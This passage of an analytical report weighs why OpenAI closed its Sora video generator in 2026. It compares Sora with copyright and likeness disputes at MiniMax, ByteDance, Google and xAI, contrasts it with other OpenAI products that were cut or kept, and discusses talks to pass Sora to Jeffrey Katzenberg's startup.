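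Judge Stanley Blumenfeld Jr. refused to dismiss the claims on 22 May 2026. He wrote that the studios had plausibly alleged "widespread, intentional acts of direct and secondary infringement", according to MLex's *Minimax fails to beat US copyright infringement claims by movie studios* (2026). This was the first of these rulings on a video generator, and it came two months after OpenAI decided to close Sora.

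MiniMax has since counterclaimed that Disney accepted Hailuo's terms of use when its researchers tested the generator before suing, and so either broke a contract or must cover MiniMax's losses. Disney denies that there was a contract. Williams calls the issue unique among these copyright cases. A court would probably be reluctant to accept the argument, because any AI company could then use its terms to make rights holders pay for gathering evidence against it.

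MiniMax also shows that a company can go public during a dispute like this. When the studios sued, it was worth about $3 billion and planning to sell shares, according to Bloomberg Law's *Disney, Universal, Warner Bros. Sue Chinese AI Startup MiniMax* (2025). It listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 with the case still pending. OpenAI faced no studio lawsuit over Sora, so Sora's copyright trouble probably would not have blocked a listing. It could still have made one more awkward, since American investors might worry more than those in Hong Kong about a judgment from an American court.

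### ByteDance and Google

In February 2026 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, released the video generator Seedance 2.0. A clip with lifelike versions of Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt went viral, and the Motion Picture Association condemned the company for using copyrighted works without permission on a large scale, according to Particle News' *Roger Avary Unveils Three AI-Driven Films*. Like the complaints about Sora, this one involved both characters and faces.

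ByteDance promised stronger safeguards, and in March it reportedly postponed the model's international launch while it dealt with the studios' complaints. If so, this is the best example among the four companies of a dispute with rights holders holding back a video generator, and it shows that such pressure could change a very large company's plans in the weeks before Sora closed. But ByteDance delayed its release to add filters, which is closer to what OpenAI did in October than to OpenAI's closure of Sora in March.

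A lawsuit over ByteDance's training data is also going ahead. Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit* reports that in October a federal judge in California refused to dismiss claims that ByteDance had taken millions of YouTube videos to train its video models. The judge found it plausible that the company had got around at least some of YouTube's technical barriers. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Ltgn v. AI cs in United States* (2026) lists a case against ByteDance by Ted Entertainment, which is also suing OpenAI over Sora, so the ruling was probably in that case. It makes the similar claim against OpenAI look somewhat stronger, but it came too late to affect the closure.

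Disney sent Google a cease-and-desist letter in December 2025, accusing it of infringing on a massive scale, both by training on Disney's works and by letting people generate Disney's characters. Google took down some AI videos of the characters from YouTube and pointed to the controls it already gave copyright owners. It kept its Veo video model, and Disney does not seem to have sued.

Google is the most useful comparison because it is an American company with a lot to lose in an American court, and its video generator, Veo, is only a small part of its business. It could have dropped Veo as easily as OpenAI dropped Sora. It also designs its own AI chips and makes large profits from advertising, so it was under less pressure to choose between video and other projects. The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* similarly contrasts OpenAI, which cut Sora along with other "side projects"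 that needed many servers, with Google and Elon Musk's xAI, which continued working on video.

xAI shows that even a severe likeness scandal need not end a product. In January 2026 users of its chatbot, Grok, generated sexualised images of real women, and regulators in several countries opened investigations. The company restricted what users could do to pictures of real people but went on offering image and video generation. Musk is unusually willing to put up with bad publicity, however, so OpenAI might have given up a product in the same position.

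These cases make it unlikely that complaints from studios or performers were enough by themselves to close Sora. Companies under heavier legal pressure kept similar products, and OpenAI differed from Google mainly in finding it harder to spare the chips. The cases are much weaker evidence against the complaints having played a smaller part. OpenAI could do without Sora more easily than Midjourney could do without its generator, and a modest legal worry may be enough to make a company close a product it doesn't need.

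### What else OpenAI cut, and what it kept

Comparing OpenAI's own products avoids some of these problems, because the same executives were allocating a shared supply of chips among them and preparing the company for a stock market listing.

| Product | Trouble with rights holders | What OpenAI did around March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sora app | Widespread complaints | Closed it |
| Sora API | Little known, apart from complaints about the model | Announced its end |
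| Sora pilot for studios | None known | Ended it |
| Instant Checkout | None known | Cut it back |
| Adult mode in ChatGPT | None known | Gave it lower priority |
| Image generator in ChatGPT | Complaints about imitated styles | Kept it |
| ChatGPT itself | Many copyright lawsuits | Kept it |

Trouble with rights holders does not reliably predict which products OpenAI cut. The company dropped or scaled back products that had caused no such trouble, and kept the two that had caused some of the most.

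Instant Checkout let people buy goods without leaving a ChatGPT conversation. OpenAI launched it on 29 September 2025, the day before Sora 2, and in March 2026 went back to letting sellers handle payment. No actor or film studio had reason to object to it. It also needed few chips compared with a video generator, so Simo's warning to staff about "side quests" explains the cut better than the compute shortage does. OpenAI was apparently trying to save its employees' attention as well as its chips, and Sora took up both.

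Among OpenAI's products, the image generator is the closest to a controlled comparison with Sora 2. When the company added a new version to ChatGPT in March 2025, users turned their family photos into pictures that looked like scenes from Studio Ghibli films. Artists and fans of the studio objected. Altman said the demand was melting OpenAI's chips, and the company had to limit how many pictures people could make. Like Sora 2, the image generator drew complaints about imitation and ran short of compute, but OpenAI kept it.

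Copyright generally doesn't protect a style, so a portrait in the manner of Ghibli is legally safer than a clip of Pikachu. But the test by Hoag and colleagues showed that OpenAI's image generators can reproduce characters as well as styles. If OpenAI had wanted to get rid of products that might copy somebody's character, it would have had reason to drop its image generators too.

Popularity and cost better explain why OpenAI's image generator survived. Brad Lightcap, then the company's chief operating officer, said more than 130 million people used it in its first week, whereas Sora had about one million daily users at its peak. A still image also takes much less processing than ten seconds of video with sound.

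The disputes may still have contributed to the closure by reducing use. The comparison suggests that OpenAI will tolerate complaints and a shortage of chips if enough people want the product, so the restrictions of October 2025 would have mattered if they kept Sora from becoming that popular. But Sora would have needed an enormous number of extra users to be comparable to the image generator, and each one would have added to OpenAI's costs.

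ChatGPT is an even clearer example of OpenAI accepting legal risk. Authors and newspapers have sued over its training, and by October 2026 the combined case in New York had reached motions for summary judgment, which ask a judge to decide claims without a trial. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, argued in a brief against OpenAI that training on copyrighted works does not serve a new purpose and that a market for training licences already exists. Williams reports that OpenAI also faced a demand for sanctions over deleted chat logs, and replied that it had preserved 50 billion chats.

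OpenAI's willingness to fight the copyright case over ChatGPT shows that its executives were used to large copyright claims, and that another would not have shocked them. It doesn't prove that OpenAI would have fought for Sora, because ChatGPT brings in most of the company's money and OpenAI could hardly close it.

### The API and the studio pilot

The complaints about the use of people's faces centred on the public app, where anyone could post videos for strangers to watch. If OpenAI had wanted to avoid those complaints, it could have closed the app and kept selling the model to businesses.

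The API would have been the natural part to keep, because its customers paid for every video and its rules already barred copyrighted characters. The main argument against keeping it was probably economic, since OpenAI may have expected to earn more by using the same chips for coding, even if it made a small profit on each clip.

There was also a legal argument against keeping the API, because OpenAI could see what a developer's customers requested but had less control over how the developer presented or distributed the videos. If OpenAI's filter had failed to block a video of Pikachu, the failure would have been just as embarrassing on another company's website. But OpenAI can't have thought this risk urgent, since it kept the API running for five months after the app closed.

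The pilot for studios was even safer, because Disney's own staff would have made the videos and checked the results. OpenAI ended the pilot even though it was probably the version of Sora least likely to upset Disney.

A pilot with a few users would not have needed many chips. But OpenAI would have had to keep improving the model to retain professional customers, and it had just stopped training a new one because of the cost. The cost of development explains the end of the pilot much better than concern about fake videos of celebrities.

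The end of the API and the pilot is strong evidence against the view that OpenAI wanted to escape complaints about users' videos. It barely weakens the case that OpenAI feared claims over training data, because that fear could still explain why it ended all three.

### The talks to revive Sora

By late September 2026 the API had also ended, and nobody outside OpenAI could use Sora. On 12 October, according to Sina's *消息称OpenAI计划“复活”Sora* (2026), The Information reported that OpenAI was negotiating to hand Sora to a startup that makes AI video technology for films. Jeffrey Katzenberg, a co-founder of DreamWorks Animation, had started the startup a few months earlier with Bill Peebles, the former head of Sora, and Sujay Jaswa, a former chief financial officer of Dropbox.

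According to *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the report, the startup plans to take over Sora, adapt it and sell software or services to film-makers, but the two sides had not agreed on terms. It was also unclear whether the startup would get the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what the model does. Without the weights, the startup might get the code and perhaps the name, but would have to train a model again.

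It may have intended to do that anyway. In September, The Information's *Jeffrey Katzenberg Teams Up with Former OpenAI Sora Head* reported that the company would train its own video models and try to win over film-makers. Katzenberg described his plans differently that month to Waxman (2026), in *Forget Quibi; Jeffrey Katzenberg Is Launching a Next-Gen AI Animation Studio*, saying he wanted to start a studio to make films and television programmes with AI. He could be planning to do both, since a studio would be a good place to try out the tools.

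The founders' timing is better than it would have been in March, when Sora 2 closed. The Information's *Utopai Becomes a Unicorn as Video AI Takes Off* describes a "quiet renaissance" in video AI and reports that Utopai, a rival startup, has reached a valuation of $1 billion.

### What a sale would imply about legal risk

A tool for professional film-makers would avoid most of the trouble Sora had in October 2025. A production company normally gets permission for the characters and actors it uses, and its lawyers check a film before release. The company also has little reason to make a video of Martin Luther King Jr. stealing groceries. If an editor accidentally generated Darth Vader, someone would probably notice before the film was released.

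A sale would not cancel claims against OpenAI for copying videos to train Sora, and a studio might also object to a new company using the resulting model. Professional customers may be more careful about this legal risk than the app's users were, because a film-maker needs to sell the finished film, and distributors and insurers may ask whether anyone else could claim rights in it. A startup that trained a new model on licensed material could give them more assurance, though it would have to pay for the licences and the chips.

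OpenAI's willingness to discuss selling Sora is slight evidence that it does not consider the model too legally risky to use. A company that did would be unlikely to offer it to anyone, especially people who want to sell it to Hollywood. Katzenberg knows the rights holders' position well, since the studios' lawsuits against Midjourney cover Shrek, one of DreamWorks' best-known characters. He would be unlikely to build a business on Sora if he expected rights holders' lawsuits to shut it down.

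But the talks do little to show which explanation for the closure is right. A sale would suit a company worried about lawsuits, because the startup would be responsible for new videos, and it would suit a company short of chips if the startup paid for its own. The talks also began months after the closure, by which time OpenAI had won arguments based on *Cox* and may have been less worried about its legal position than in March.

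The terms of a deal would be more informative. Sellers often promise to cover a buyer's losses from legal problems that predate the sale. If OpenAI gave the startup the weights and promised to pay for any claims over how it had trained them, it would presumably think those claims were small or weak. If it kept the weights and sold only the code, it might be worried about the training data or want the model for its robotics research.
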